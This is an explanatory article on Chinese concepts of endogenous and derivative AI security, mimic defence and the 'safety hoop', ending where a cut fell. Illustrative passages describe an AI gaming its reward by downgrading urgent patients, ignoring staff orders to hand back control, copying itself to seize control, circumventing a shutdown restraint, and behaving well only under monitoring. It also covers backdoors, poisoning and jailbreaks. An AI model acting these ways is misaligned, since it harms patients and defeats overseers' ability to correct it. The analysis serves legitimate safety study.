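# Endogenous and derivative AI security in Chinese scholarship and policy

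## What do Chinese writers mean by endogenous and derivative AI security?

Chinese writers on artificial intelligence often divide its dangers into two classes. *Endogenous security* (内生安全, *neisheng anquan*) covers problems that arise inside an AI system, from its data, its algorithms, the trained model or the software that runs it. *Derivative security* (衍生安全, *yansheng anquan*) covers harm to people, society or the state that AI causes or makes possible. If a chatbot invents a drug dosage, the error is an endogenous problem, and if a patient follows the advice and is poisoned, that harm is a derivative one.

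Word for word, the two phrases sound like kinds of protection, but in this usage they stand for kinds of trouble. An author who lists "endogenous security" among the risks of a model means that the model has faults of its own. (Some Chinese computer scientists also use 内生安全 for a method of defence, which is a different matter.)

### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全), the second half of both terms, is the everyday Chinese word for being out of danger. It covers both safety, which in English usually means freedom from accidents (as with a seat belt), and security, which usually means protection from attack (as with a door lock). An author can write a whole article on AI *anquan* without deciding which of the two it is about. Translators into English have to choose, and they don't all choose the same word.

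In 2020, the cybersecurity engineer Fang Binxing published a Chinese book titled 人工智能安全, "AI *anquan*". The English title of Fang (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, uses two nouns where the Chinese title has one. Wu, Wang and Shi (2026) write "security and safety" throughout *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* and shorten it to "SS". The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the first version of the main official guidance on AI risk, uses "safety risks", "security risks" and "safety and security risks" within a few pages of one another without explaining any difference.

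Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, divide the risks of language models into "internal safety" and "application security". They are distinguishing problems that start inside the model from problems that an outside party triggers. The English terms could easily be misread as a contrast between safety and security, but the Chinese uses *anquan* for both.

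Fang's English labels are even more misleading. The book treats "AI for security, AI security and AI safety" as separate topics, and its chapter *AI Security* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI security" as shorthand for "AI intrinsic security", meaning weaknesses inside the system. That leaves "AI safety" for the derivative class. Researchers who write in English mostly use "AI safety" more broadly, and much of what they mean by it is work on faults inside models.

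*Anquan* also has a broader political meaning than either English word normally has. In 2018 the state think tank CAICT published a white paper on AI *anquan*. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the paper's list of security applications includes "information censorship" and "public opinion monitoring" alongside intrusion detection.

English translations of the first halves of the two terms also vary. For 内生 ("growing from within"), Wu and colleagues use "endogenous", Gu and colleagues "intrinsic", TC260 "inherent" and Jia and colleagues "internal". Nie and Ji (2026), in *人工智能源头治理* (roughly, "governing AI at the source"), use "endogenous technological risks" and give biased algorithms, polluted data and models that nobody can explain as examples. 衍生 is translated as "derivative" or "derived", and Wu and colleagues also write of "secondary" risks. These differences are translators' preferences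 and do not mark separate theories.

"Inherent" suggests that a defect cannot be removed, though, while 内生 describes only where it comes from. Some endogenous problems may be permanent. At a conference in January 2026, the engineer Wu Jiangxing argued that hallucination (a model's confident invention of falsehoods) follows from the statistical nature of training data and cannot be eliminated (Ma 2026, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, in the newspaper *Global Times*). But TC260's list of "inherent" risks also includes careless labelling of training data, which a developer can fix by hiring better annotators and giving them clearer instructions.

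### The two classes, and a third idea beside them

Gu and colleagues give the simplest definition of the endogenous class. They treat a weakness in any part of an AI system as a matter of intrinsic security, and they list the parts as data, framework, algorithm, model and operation. Jia and colleagues add that an endogenous risk must come from the model's own technical character, its defects or its unexpected spontaneous behaviour, and usually arises without a malicious outsider. They compare endogenous security to a person's constitution, and resistance to attack to the immune system.

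The two definitions classify hallucinations the same way but differ on attacks. Suppose an attacker alters a few pixels of a photograph so that a model misreads it. Under Gu and colleagues' definition, this is an intrinsic problem because the attack exploits a weakness in the model. Jia and colleagues put it in their other class, *application security* (应用安全), because an outsider started it. Some Chinese schemes replace the derivative class with application risk, meaning risk from how people use, misuse or attack AI, while others include both.

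The consequences of endogenous faults may be the clearest derivative problems, but derivative problems can also arise without any fault. Wu and colleagues include privacy leaks, algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes among the secondary risks of AI, and a deepfake does harm because the software works well. The same is true of a model that writes flawless fraudulent emails, or one that does a clerk's job well enough to replace the clerk.

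Many authors add a third idea to these two classes, *AI for security*, which means using AI as a tool of defence or attack. Chinese authors often express it with the verb 赋能, "to empower", as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *人工智能赋能网络空间安全*, whose English title is "Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity". In lecture slides for students at Zhejiang University, *人工智能安全*, Ji presents AI as a double-edged sword. AI can help with security, as in a detector that catches fraudulent phone calls with up to 90 per cent accuracy, but it can also create new problems, as when a self-driving car mistakes a slightly altered stop sign for a green light.

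Attackers can also use AI. Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) describe automated floods of traffic that knock a service offline, lifelike impersonation and precisely targeted malicious code in *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略*, a paper on AI-empowered cyberattacks. The third idea overlaps with the derivative class here, since an AI-assisted break-in is both a use of AI in security work and a harm that AI makes possible. Wu and colleagues avoid this overlap by defining their version of the third category to include only uses of AI that solve existing security problems without creating new ones.

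### A hospital example

An invented case shows how the three ideas apply to one model. A hospital buys a model that reads chest scans and decides which patients a doctor should see first. The developers trained it mostly on scans from one make of scanner, but the hospital uses another, so the model misses some collapsed lungs and marks those patients as able to wait. This is an endogenous problem because the fault lies in the data and in what the model learned from them, not in an attack or misuse. It is still endogenous if a nurse catches every mistake.

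On other days nobody catches them. A patient with a collapsed lung waits four hours and dies, the family goes to the newspapers, and people in the district start to avoid the hospital. The death and the loss of trust are derivative problems. Misuse can also cause derivative problems, even when the model has no fault. For example, an administrator might use its accurate scores to turn away patients who look expensive to treat.

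The hospital also uses the supplier's software to monitor its computer network for unusual traffic, and the software once stops a gang from encrypting the patient records. This is AI for security, and its success is not evidence that the scan reader is reliable. A ministry that counted both under "AI *anquan*" would be combining two different things.

A real case comes close to the first half of the story. Jia and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of the 50 most common prescription drugs. Of the 500 answers, 54 per cent agreed with the scientific consensus. Experts judged that 42 per cent could lead to mild or moderate harm and 22 per cent to serious harm or death. No attacker was involved, and any patient with an ordinary question could have received such an answer. Jia and colleagues have no derivative class for such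 an injury. Instead, they score its severity, which helps to decide whether the risk counts as high, medium or low.

TC260 dealt with the same kind of error differently in 2024, listing it twice. It counts hallucination as an "inherent" risk, under unreliable output, and again as a risk of application, where "smart diagnosis and treatment" is one of the settings in which a model's mistakes threaten people's lives and property. The double listing causes little trouble for hospital errors, because the developer can work on the model and the hospital can independently have a doctor check its output. Blame is harder to divide, as Weng (2025) points out in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, because when biased training data lead a medical AI to recommend the wrong treatment, the data supplier, the engineers or the hospital could be responsible.

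### Who issues the documents, and what force they have

Three Chinese bodies come up constantly in this subject. One is CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its white papers and similar reports analyse a field and recommend what government and companies should do. They are not binding, but they carry some weight. CAICT wrote *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (2020), an AI security framework for companies, with Baidu, Tencent and other firms under the guidance of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau, so some of the intended readers helped draft it.

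*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the Cyberspace Administration of China the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The agency can issue rules that companies must obey, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI services.

TC260 is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It works under the Cyberspace Administration and drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. It also published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The Framework sets out principles, classifies risks and recommends measures against them. Companies are not legally required to follow it.

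The Framework's influence comes from the standards that follow it. Sheehan and Singer note that four months after the first version, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the voluntary risk guidance of NIST, the US standards agency, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

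Companies have to show that they comply with a binding standard. One Chinese standard for generative AI names more than 30 specific safety risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, describes it as setting out detailed procedures for training data and generated content that companies "must adopt". TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides, which are less binding. The foreword to TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide on the secure use of AI, describes the series as technical documents related to standards, with guidance on how to put those standards into practice. Moving a risk from one class to another in a white paper may change how readers think about it, while the same move in a binding standard could change what a company has to test.

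### Misalignment, loss of control and the puzzle they pose

Two dangers are harder to classify as endogenous or derivative than a misread scan is. One is *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. Weng, drawing on earlier work by Amodei and colleagues, describes systems that act against their designers' purpose to meet their training goals. The hospital's model would be misaligned if its developers had rewarded it for short queues and it had learned that calling doubtful cases "not urgent" keeps queues short. It might read the scans very well but use the readings in a way the doctors did not want.

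*Loss of control* (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. In the hospital example, the model would keep rearranging appointments through the scheduling software after the staff told it to hand the queue back to the nurses. TC260's first Framework described a far more extreme version, in which an AI acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. A misaligned model is still under control if the staff can switch it off, and they can lose control of a perfectly obedient one if a hacker locks them out.

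Both dangers can begin inside an AI system and cause harm outside it. Jia and colleagues list conflicts between a model's training objectives among the internal sources of endogenous risk, and such conflicts are one way misalignment can start. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the dangers of a future general AI, traces those dangers to unexplainable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable autonomous consciousness. These sources are all internal, but in 2024 TC260 classified AI becoming uncontrollable as an ethical risk of application.

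The fault was easy to tell from the damage in the case of the misread scan. This is much harder with a system that resists its operators, because gathering resources and blocking the staff are both the fault and actions in the outside world. Weng describes errors growing both inside the system, where training can harden an early mistake into a habit, and outside it, where every decision sets off a new chain of causes. An author who classifies risks by where they start will call loss of control endogenous, while one who classifies them by where they do damage will call it derivative. The more important question is whether the choice of label would change what anyone does about the risk.

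## Where did the division come from?

The clearest early source of the division is Fang Binxing, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who came to AI from network security. The publisher's note to Fang's 2025 volume also lists posts at universities in Guangzhou and Shenzhen and at China Electronic Corporation, and the chairmanship of a network security committee in the China Association for Standardization.

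Fang set out his views in a talk, 人工智能安全之我见 ("My view of AI *anquan*"), and in the book 人工智能安全. According to the bibliography of a later Chinese book with the same title, an online account called Turing AI (图灵人工智能) posted the talk on 15 June 2020, and a Beijing publisher published Fang's book the same year. Springer released the English volume in July 2025, with Fang as editor and other researchers as co-authors of some chapters.

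### Was Fang the first?

Chinese writers were sorting the dangers of AI well before 2020, so these dates don't make Fang the inventor of the pair. By 2017, they had put criminal misuse, technical defects and the distant worry about superintelligence under separate headings. CAICT's 2018 white paper, in DigiChina's translation, dates concern about the security and ethics of AI back to 1942, when Isaac Asimov proposed three laws of robotics. TC260 published a white paper on standards for AI security in October 2019. An online edition of 人工智能安全, apparently Fang's book, lists both white papers among its references, so Fang was probably building on them.

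One of the two terms was also already in use, but for a strength rather than a class of faults. At a 2019 cybersecurity conference in Beijing, Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of the security company Qi An Xin, announced that network security had entered the age of 内生安全. Huanqiu (2019) reported in *我国加快实现网络“内生安全”* that he meant a capacity for defence that keeps growing from within an organisation's own information systems.

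### An argument about any new technology

Fang's argument applies to new technologies in general, including AI. A new technology can be used to improve security, but it also has weaknesses of its own, and those weaknesses can endanger other fields.

A networked camera illustrates this, though the example isn't Fang's. A shopkeeper installs one to catch burglars, so the camera serves security. Its factory password is "admin" and any stranger can log in, so it also has a weakness of its own. A stranger then takes control of ten thousand such cameras and floods a hospital's website with traffic until the site goes down. The shopkeeper may never notice, because the camera is still filming the shop.

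The shopkeeper's ignorance is a good reason to separate the two classes of problem. A weak system often endangers people other than its owner, and the owner may see little reason to pay for a repair. Engineers who checked only whether the camera still worked would miss what happened to the hospital.

Applied to AI, the same three steps give AI for security, endogenous security and derivative security. Spam filtering is an example of AI for security, and according to Ji's slides, Google's filters recognise 99.9 per cent of spam and phishing mail. The Springer volume also moves from AI's uses in security to its weaknesses. Right after a chapter on AI for cyberspace security, Gu and colleagues ask whether AI, "as a new technology", has intrinsic security problems. They expect some because AI systems are complex.

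The last step of the argument is the hardest to apply because it ties harm in other fields to weaknesses in the technology, and a deepfake can cause harm without any such weakness. Xinmin Weekly (2020), a news magazine, described the face-swapping app Zao, which became a sensation within a day and disappeared from the app stores the next. It also described software that can turn a single photograph of someone who can't dance into a video of them dancing expertly, and warned that a faked speech by a national leader could threaten social stability or even national security.

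It seems better to separate faults in a model from abuse of a model that works, because the remedies differ. A developer can repair a faulty model, but no repair will stop a good video generator from producing convincing videos. Someone could still defend the argument by counting openness to abuse as a weakness, but every useful tool can be abused, so tracing harm to a weakness would no longer explain anything.

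### Five places for a fault

Failures that other sources describe show what can go wrong in each of the five parts that Gu and colleagues distinguish.

The standard attack on training data is poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the data. *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望* (Li, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of AI resilience that Fang co-wrote, describes a method that can quickly check a training set for planted triggers, even when the set has a million or more samples, too many for people to review carefully.

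A framework is the software that developers use to build and run models. In September 2020 the Chinese security company 360 announced 24 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, Google's widely used framework. Security engineers have dealt with this kind of software flaw for decades. The flaws are serious because many products depend on the same framework, and a product can inherit them however carefully its developer trained the model.

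Ji's altered stop sign can serve as an example of an algorithm security problem, since the car misreads the sign even though its camera is working and a human driver would read it easily. But the error also depends on what the particular model has learned, so another author could reasonably classify it under model security.

Xinmin Weekly gives a clearer example of a fault in the model. During training, somebody leaves a back door in a face-recognition system. The system correctly recognises a certain person wearing a certain pair of glasses, but it also identifies anyone else wearing those glasses as that person. The back door is hard to find by ordinary testing because the model makes no mistakes until someone else wears the glasses.

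Operation covers what happens once the system is running. Li and colleagues mention hardware faults, shortages of computing power and broken communications, any of which can stop a sound model from working. They also discuss theft, where an outsider copies a model by querying it through its public interface. The model behaves normally throughout, so monitoring it for abnormal behaviour does not detect the theft. Other researchers have had more success by looking for suspicious patterns in the queries.

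The list is useful mainly because the five parts need different repairs. A framework's maintainers can patch a flaw once for all users. A planted back door is much harder to remove, and engineers may have to prune neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs or train a clean copy from scratch. Li and colleagues report that training a model to withstand deceptive inputs can cost more than ten times as much as normal training and usually makes the model less useful. A company that finds its model misreading signs therefore has to weigh robustness against cost and usefulness, which a company with a buggy web server rarely has to do.

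### The AI actant and its safety hoop

If a thief enters a bank vault by wearing glasses that trigger a back door in the face-recognition model, an endogenous fault has led to a derivative problem for the bank.

Fang also considers a machine that does the damage itself, which he calls a 人工智能行为体, literally an "AI action entity". The Springer volume translates this as "artificial intelligence actant", or AIA, and covers the concept, the security problems such machines may cause, and ways to assess and detect them. "Actant" is a rare word in English, found mostly in literary and social theory, where it means anything that acts, human or not. The Chinese word 行为体 is more familiar. Scholars of international relations use it for "actors" in world politics, such as states.

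Chinese researchers now discuss much of this as embodied intelligence (具身智能), meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. In 2025 the China Computer Federation published *具身智能安全*, a report on a meeting of more than 20 specialists. Its examples include robots, mechanical arms and self-driving cars, and it mentions the pairing of DeepSeek's language models with Unitree's robots. The report warns that attackers could exploit these systems' hardware, software, algorithms or data to cause harm in the real world. A fault in any of Gu and colleagues' five parts can injure a bystander if the system controls a physical body.

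To control the dangerous actant, Fang proposes a *safety hoop* (保险箍), a restraint that does not depend on the machine's good behaviour. The word 箍 means a band or hoop, and many Chinese readers will think of the golden band on the Monkey King's head in the novel *Journey to the West*. The Monkey King is far stronger than the monk he serves, but the monk can recite a spell that tightens the band until the Monkey King obeys.

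A restraint like this makes sense only if the machine can act, its actions can cause serious damage, and its operators have some reason not to trust its decisions. A chess program meets none of these conditions in any meaningful way. A factory robot that follows a fixed script meets the first two, but an ordinary emergency stop is probably enough for it, because it is more predictable than the machines the hoop is meant for.

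The idea has survived in changing forms. A diagram in Li and colleagues' survey includes an "embodied-intelligence safety hoop". The example seems to show a household robot with tasks such as baking bread and turning on the television, and a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safety limits) that orders it to harm the person in front of it. The words "anomaly monitoring, emergency cut-off" appear near the hoop. They suggest that the hoop is a device that watches the robot and stops it when something looks wrong, but the survey's text doesn't explain it.

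The Chinese Academy of Engineering has since used the name for something much larger, in a 2025 consulting project called 国家级大模型监管保险箍模式研究, roughly "research on a safety-hoop model for the national supervision of large models". Jia and colleagues acknowledge funding from the project in their study of 523 cases. As a consulting project, it will probably produce advice to government. The article doesn't describe a hoop, but it recommends a national platform that would offer content filtering, risk detection and compliance audits to the whole industry. If the project's hoop is a platform of this kind, the idea has grown from a band around one robot into a public service for thousands of models, though both versions are still proposals.

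### How far the comparison with older technologies goes

Treating AI like earlier technologies has practical advantages. Engineers already know how to report a flaw in TensorFlow, issue a patch and check that users have installed it, and they don't need a theory of intelligence to start. Fang's scheme also doesn't depend on whether a machine could have a mind, so someone who thinks machine consciousness is nonsense can still accept all of Fang's claims about weaknesses. Liu and colleagues make a much more speculative claim by counting autonomous consciousness among the dangers of a future general AI.

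This argument is so general that it reveals little about AI in particular. The same pattern fits kitchen knives, cars and the telephone network, which all serve security in some way, have defects and can hurt outsiders. Engineers can use the pattern as a list of places to look for problems, but not to judge how likely each problem is or whether AI will follow the pattern to the end.

Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, make a related objection to the idea that the world should govern AI as it has governed nuclear technology. They argue that people who group the two as "disruptive technology" stress the similarities and overlook real differences, both in the technologies themselves and in how they affect the world. The objection applies less to Fang's argument, which borrows far less from any single precedent. Within that argument, it applies most to the case of the actant, where AI differs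 most from earlier technologies.

The hijacked camera did no harm until a stranger took it over. Older technologies mostly follow this pattern, in which a tool has a weakness and an accident or a person turns it into harm. A machine that makes its own plans can turn a weakness into harm itself. Fang clearly recognized this, since he proposed the hoop to restrain such machines. But he still classed them as a derivative problem, one more way in which a technology can endanger other fields.

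The hoop in turn depends on assumptions about the machine, one of which is that the restraint can recognise harmful behaviour in time. Li and colleagues say that current methods mostly monitor a single kind of signal and tend to miss complicated or combined failures. A robot that leaves the gas on is harder to recognise as dangerous than one that raises a knife over a person, and it may look normal until the explosion.

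Another assumption is that the machine will not work around the restraint. In their survey, Li and colleagues report as good news that robots with a damaged limb can now find a new way of moving by trial and error and finish the task anyway. Such a robot may respond to a motor that the hoop has switched off as it would to a damaged limb. It could then get around the hoop just by persisting at its task, without any hostility or wish for freedom. Li and colleagues also describe systems that go on learning after deployment, and say that researchers have done too little to keep such self-improvement safe and explainable. As a robot learns, a hoop that once restrained it might stop working.

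The hoop is also a new technology, so Fang's argument applies to it. It can serve security, it will have weaknesses, and those weaknesses can endanger others. An attacker who controlled a single robot's hoop could stop that robot, or perhaps release it. One who controlled a national system could gain power over every model that relied on it.

Liu and colleagues would start with the AI itself. They want to assess a general AI's capabilities, motives and behaviour, restrict its basic values during research, and then select its motives and give it human values before people come to depend on it. A hoop, by contrast, deals only with behaviour. This is an advantage if nobody can read a machine's motives reliably, but a serious gap if the machine is clever enough to behave well whenever it is being monitored.

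The closing chapter of the Springer volume, *The Future of AI Security*, offers a clue to why Fang preferred the outside route. Gu and Fang (2025) ask whether advances in information technology will provide a "perfect solution" to AI security problems, meaning weaknesses inside the system. They ask how to "prevent and control" AI safety threats, their term for the derivative class. The difference may only be one of wording. Taken literally, though, it makes faults inside a system a matter for engineers to solve and a machine that acts on its own a threat for others to contain, even when the machine acts that way because of how those engineers trained it.

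## Why is "endogenous security" also the name of a method of defence?

Fang uses 内生安全 for a set of problems inside AI systems. Wu Jiangxing, also an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, uses the same term for a remedy as well, meaning protection that comes from a system's own structure. Chinese engineers promise to strengthen 内生安全 in Wu's second sense, which will puzzle readers who know only Fang's.

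*Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* (Wu, 2022) gives the two senses different names. It calls faults "endogenous security problems" and uses "endogenous safety and security" for the protection that a system gains from internal factors such as its architecture and algorithms. Wu models this protection on the immune system. Vertebrates are born with defences that clear away most invading microbes, including ones the body has never met.

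The confusion arises partly because many Chinese authors, including Jia and colleagues, leave out the word for "problem", 问题.

### Why nobody can remove every flaw

Wu's theory began with software and hardware in general. Any program or chip can do things besides its job, and Wu calls these "dark functions". In the narrow sense, they are accidents, such as a bug or a part that wears out. The broad sense also includes functions the maker deliberately hid from the user, such as a backdoor.

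Programmers can't avoid every accidental vulnerability, because the number tends to rise with the amount of code and nobody has a method for checking a complex program completely. Backdoors are hard to keep out because a modern product depends on a long international chain of designers, toolmakers and manufacturers, any of whom could insert one. Wu thinks it is almost impossible for a single country to control the whole chain. Adding a security product doesn't solve the problem, since that product has flaws of its own.

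Defenders also can't calculate the danger in advance. Wu borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which has a known probability, and uncertainty, which does not. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year, but nobody can estimate how likely an attack is through a backdoor that hasn't been found.

For these reasons, a defender can never be sure of having found every flaw. Searching still helps, because an attacker can't use a flaw once it has been repaired. Wu accepts this to some extent and wants the new architecture to work alongside conventional protection.

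### How mimic defence works

The remedy relies on what Wu calls the relatively correct axiom, which holds that everyone has shortcomings, but several people doing the same task independently rarely make the same mistake. In the 1970s, engineers proposed applying this idea to flight control by running several controllers of different designs and taking a vote among their outputs.

A fixed set of controllers can protect an aircraft against accidents, but an attacker can study the set, and an attack that works once will work again. Wu's method, *dynamic heterogeneous redundancy* (动态异构冗余), therefore uses several components that do the same job but have different designs, and keeps changing which ones are running.

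*Mimic defence* (拟态防御) is Wu's application of this architecture to network security. *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (Huang, Zheng and Shang, 2023) dates it to 2013 and traces it to Wu's work on "mimicry computing" in 2007. The inspiration was the mimic octopus, which changes its appearance to resemble other animals. A system with mimic defence changes its internal make-up while still giving the user the same service.

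Suppose an internet provider uses mimic defence for its name servers, the machines that tell a browser where to find a website. A customer types in the name of a bank, and the system sends the request to three name servers with different software and operating systems. An attacker has used a backdoor in one of them to make it return the address of a fake bank. The other two return the real address. A program called the adjudicator compares the three answers and picks the majority answer, so the customer reaches the real bank. The system then takes the server that disagreed offline and replaces it with one of a different design.

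The method's main attraction is that nobody has to know about the backdoor beforehand. An antivirus program that looks for known viruses has to recognise an attack, but the adjudicator only has to detect a disagreement. Wu even calls attacks through unknown flaws and backdoors "ineffective in principle" against such a system.

That claim is too strong, even by Wu's own account. If an attacker makes two of the servers return the same false address at the same time, that address wins the vote. Wu calls this *common-mode escape* and considers it extremely unlikely, but concedes that the architecture can't prevent it completely.

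Theft may be harder to catch than sabotage. A compromised server could answer every request correctly while sending customers' records to an outsider, and the comparison would reveal this only if the stolen data had to pass through the adjudicator. The adjudicator may also have flaws, but it can be much smaller than the servers and so easier to check.

### How much a vote helps

Suppose that each of three components gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The vote goes wrong if at least two components do. There are three possible pairs, and the probability that a given pair is wrong while the remaining component is right is *p*²(1 − *p*). The probability that all three are wrong is *p*³. The total is

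P(vote wrong) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 0.1 this gives 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, so the vote is wrong about one time in 36, compared with one time in ten for each component. With five components the figure falls below 1 per cent. Voting reduces errors only when *p* is below 0.5. At 0.5 it changes nothing, and above that it makes errors more likely.

The formula assumes that two faulty components give the same wrong answer, which is always true when the only possible answers are yes and no. If many answers are possible, two faulty components may give different wrong answers. The adjudicator then finds no majority and can raise an alarm.

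Now suppose that all three components make the same mistake on 5 per cent of inputs. The vote is wrong on all of those inputs, so its error rate can't fall below 5 per cent, even if engineers add more components with the same weakness. If each component is still wrong on 10 per cent of inputs overall and its remaining errors are independent, the vote is wrong on about 5.8 per cent, roughly twice the earlier figure. When all three make the same mistake, the adjudicator also has no disagreement to detect, so the error goes unnoticed and no component is replaced.

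Wu compares the architecture to error-correcting codes, in which a sender adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it despite noise. Under the right conditions, adding enough channels makes the probability of error as small as one likes. The simplest version of this theorem assumes that noise is random and doesn't depend on earlier noise. Components that share a flaw don't fit these assumptions, and an attacker will look for such a flaw.

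AI models are especially likely to share blind spots. Developers of different language models collect much of the same text from the web, so their models can learn the same popular falsehood. Some developers also train their models on another model's output, which passes on its mistakes along with its skills. A picture altered to fool one image classifier often fools others too. Wu himself traces hallucination to the statistics of training data, so models trained on similar data may invent the same drug dosage, and a vote among them would confirm it.

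### Voting among AI models

To apply the theory to AI, Wu's school first separates the problems that AI shares with other software from those specific to its algorithms and models. Huang and colleagues call these "common" and "individual" endogenous problems. They class poisoned data, backdoors and deceptive inputs as individual problems, even when an outsider causes them. They also describe a further kind of endogenous problem, which is the damage that follows when attackers exploit such weaknesses. Fang would call some of that damage derivative.

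The common problems make it harder to build components that fail independently. Three very different models that run on the same machine-learning framework share its flaws, so a designer also has to vary the software underneath them.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue in a Chinese article in *AI for Engineering* that dynamic heterogeneous redundancy can turn poisoned data, planted backdoors and undiscovered flaws into errors that a system can mask or correct. They report no experiment on an AI system. They also propose using generative AI to produce a wider variety of components. This could make diversity much easier to achieve, but components that come from the same model may share its mistakes, which a vote among them can't correct.

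Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested part of the idea in *HeteroGuard* at Fudan University's Institute of Big Data, where Wu also works. Language models' answers are hard to compare because two correct answers can use entirely different words. The researchers avoided this problem by using small models to classify a larger system's answers, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe as the only possible outputs.

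They gave 5,000 prompts, from ordinary requests to jailbreaks, to five language models. A committee of three judges from a pool of six then flagged each answer as harmful if at least two judges voted that way. The researchers tested all 20 possible committees and compared them with three copies of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the reference labels.

The table gives two percentages for each committee. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the committee flagged. The figures for mixed judges are medians over the 20 committees.

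| Model under test | Precision, mixed judges | Precision, three copies | Recall, mixed judges | Recall, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.5 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 49.6 |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 51.4 |
| phi-4 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 21.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1 | 32.8 | 49.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 36.6 |

Mixing the judges mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. On the two GLM models, the mixed judges raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful answers. On the two Qwen models, they raised more false alarms but missed fewer harmful answers. On phi-4, they had slightly lower precision and clearly lower recall. The typical mixed committee was clearly ahead on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, only on Qwen3.5-9B.

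One example shows the kind of shared error in the calculation. A prompt asked for a story in which a girl fights a sexist boy, who cries and begs while other girls laugh. The reference model judged phi-4's story harmful, but all three copies of Llama passed it. In a mixed committee, Llama passed it again, but the Qwen and Gemma judges outvoted Llama. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often diversity helps.

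A weakness of the comparison is that all the copies were of Llama, so the results depend on how well Llama judges as well as on how much the mixed judges differ. Testing three copies of each of the other five judges would help to separate these effects. The reference labels are also uncertain. A second AI model agreed with Qwen3-235B on 99 of 100 sampled answers, but the two could make the same mistakes, and Qwen models were also among the judges and the systems under test.

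Chen and colleagues present their method as a way to decide which answers need closer review and say it is not a complete safeguard. This seems right, since the typical mixed committee missed more than half of the harmful answers on four of the five models. Still, answers with more votes against them were more likely to be harmful.

The committees also stayed the same throughout each run, even when a judge was outvoted, so the experiment tested voting among different models but not the replacement step that Wu added to stop attackers from learning. Replacement also costs money because it requires keeping spare components ready. *Output difference feedback and system benefit control based dynamic heterogeneous redundancy architecture* (2025) proposes choosing components by weighing security against the computing resources used.

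### How to tell which sense a text intends

The word after 内生安全 usually shows which sense is meant. The term refers to faults when followed by 问题 (problem), 风险 (risk) or 威胁 (threat), and to the method of defence when followed by 机制 (mechanism), 构造 (structure) or 能力 (capability).

When no such word follows, it helps to ask whether the author wants more 内生安全 or less. In the title of Wu, Zou, Xue and colleagues (2023), *内生安全赋能网络弹性的构想、方法与策略*, 内生安全 "empowers" the resilience of networks, which a set of faults could hardly do. In a list beside 衍生安全 or 应用安全, the phrase almost certainly means a class of problems. Companies also use it loosely for protection, as Qi An Xin's chairman did in 2019, so in a sales brochure it may be unrelated to Wu's architecture.

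Readers need to take the same care with English translations. Huang and colleagues use "endogenous safety and security problems" to mean faults, but Wu's English name for the remedy is "endogenous safety and security".

Both senses can appear within a few lines. Wu, Zou and colleagues use 内生安全 in a heading as something that strengthens digital networks, then begin the text below it by warning that 内生安全问题 are everywhere in cyberspace. They later describe a 人工智能内生安全防御框架, an "AI endogenous security defence framework", which could mean a defence against endogenous faults or a defence by endogenous means. The reference to dynamic heterogeneous redundancy just before it supports the second reading, but translating it the first way would do little harm, because the framework uses endogenous means to defend against endogenous faults.

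## Do CAICT's reports use the division?

CAICT's reports use the division only in part. CAICT has published on AI *anquan* since 2018 and has sorted the risks differently almost every time. It used both terms in *人工智能风险治理报告* (AI Risk Governance Report, 2024) and *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (AI Safety Governance Research Report, 2026). CAICT's 2020 security framework for companies contains "endogenous" but not "derivative". The AI Security White Paper (2018), which DigiChina translated, and *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), a white paper on AI and data security, follow other schemes.

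| Published | Main classes of risk | Terms used for the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Network, data, algorithm, information, society, nation | Neither (in translation) |
| 2019 | Risks AI faces, risks its use causes, problems its use worsens | Neither |
| December 2020 | Infrastructure, design and development, failures in use that these cause | 内生 |
| December 2024 | Endogenous and derivative | 内生 and 衍生 |
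| January 2026 | Endogenous and derivative, later endogenous and application risk | 内生 and 衍生 |

Even where the terms stay the same, what they cover changes. A flaw in the software that runs a model counted as endogenous in 2024 but was listed as derivative just over a year later.

### Six kinds of damage

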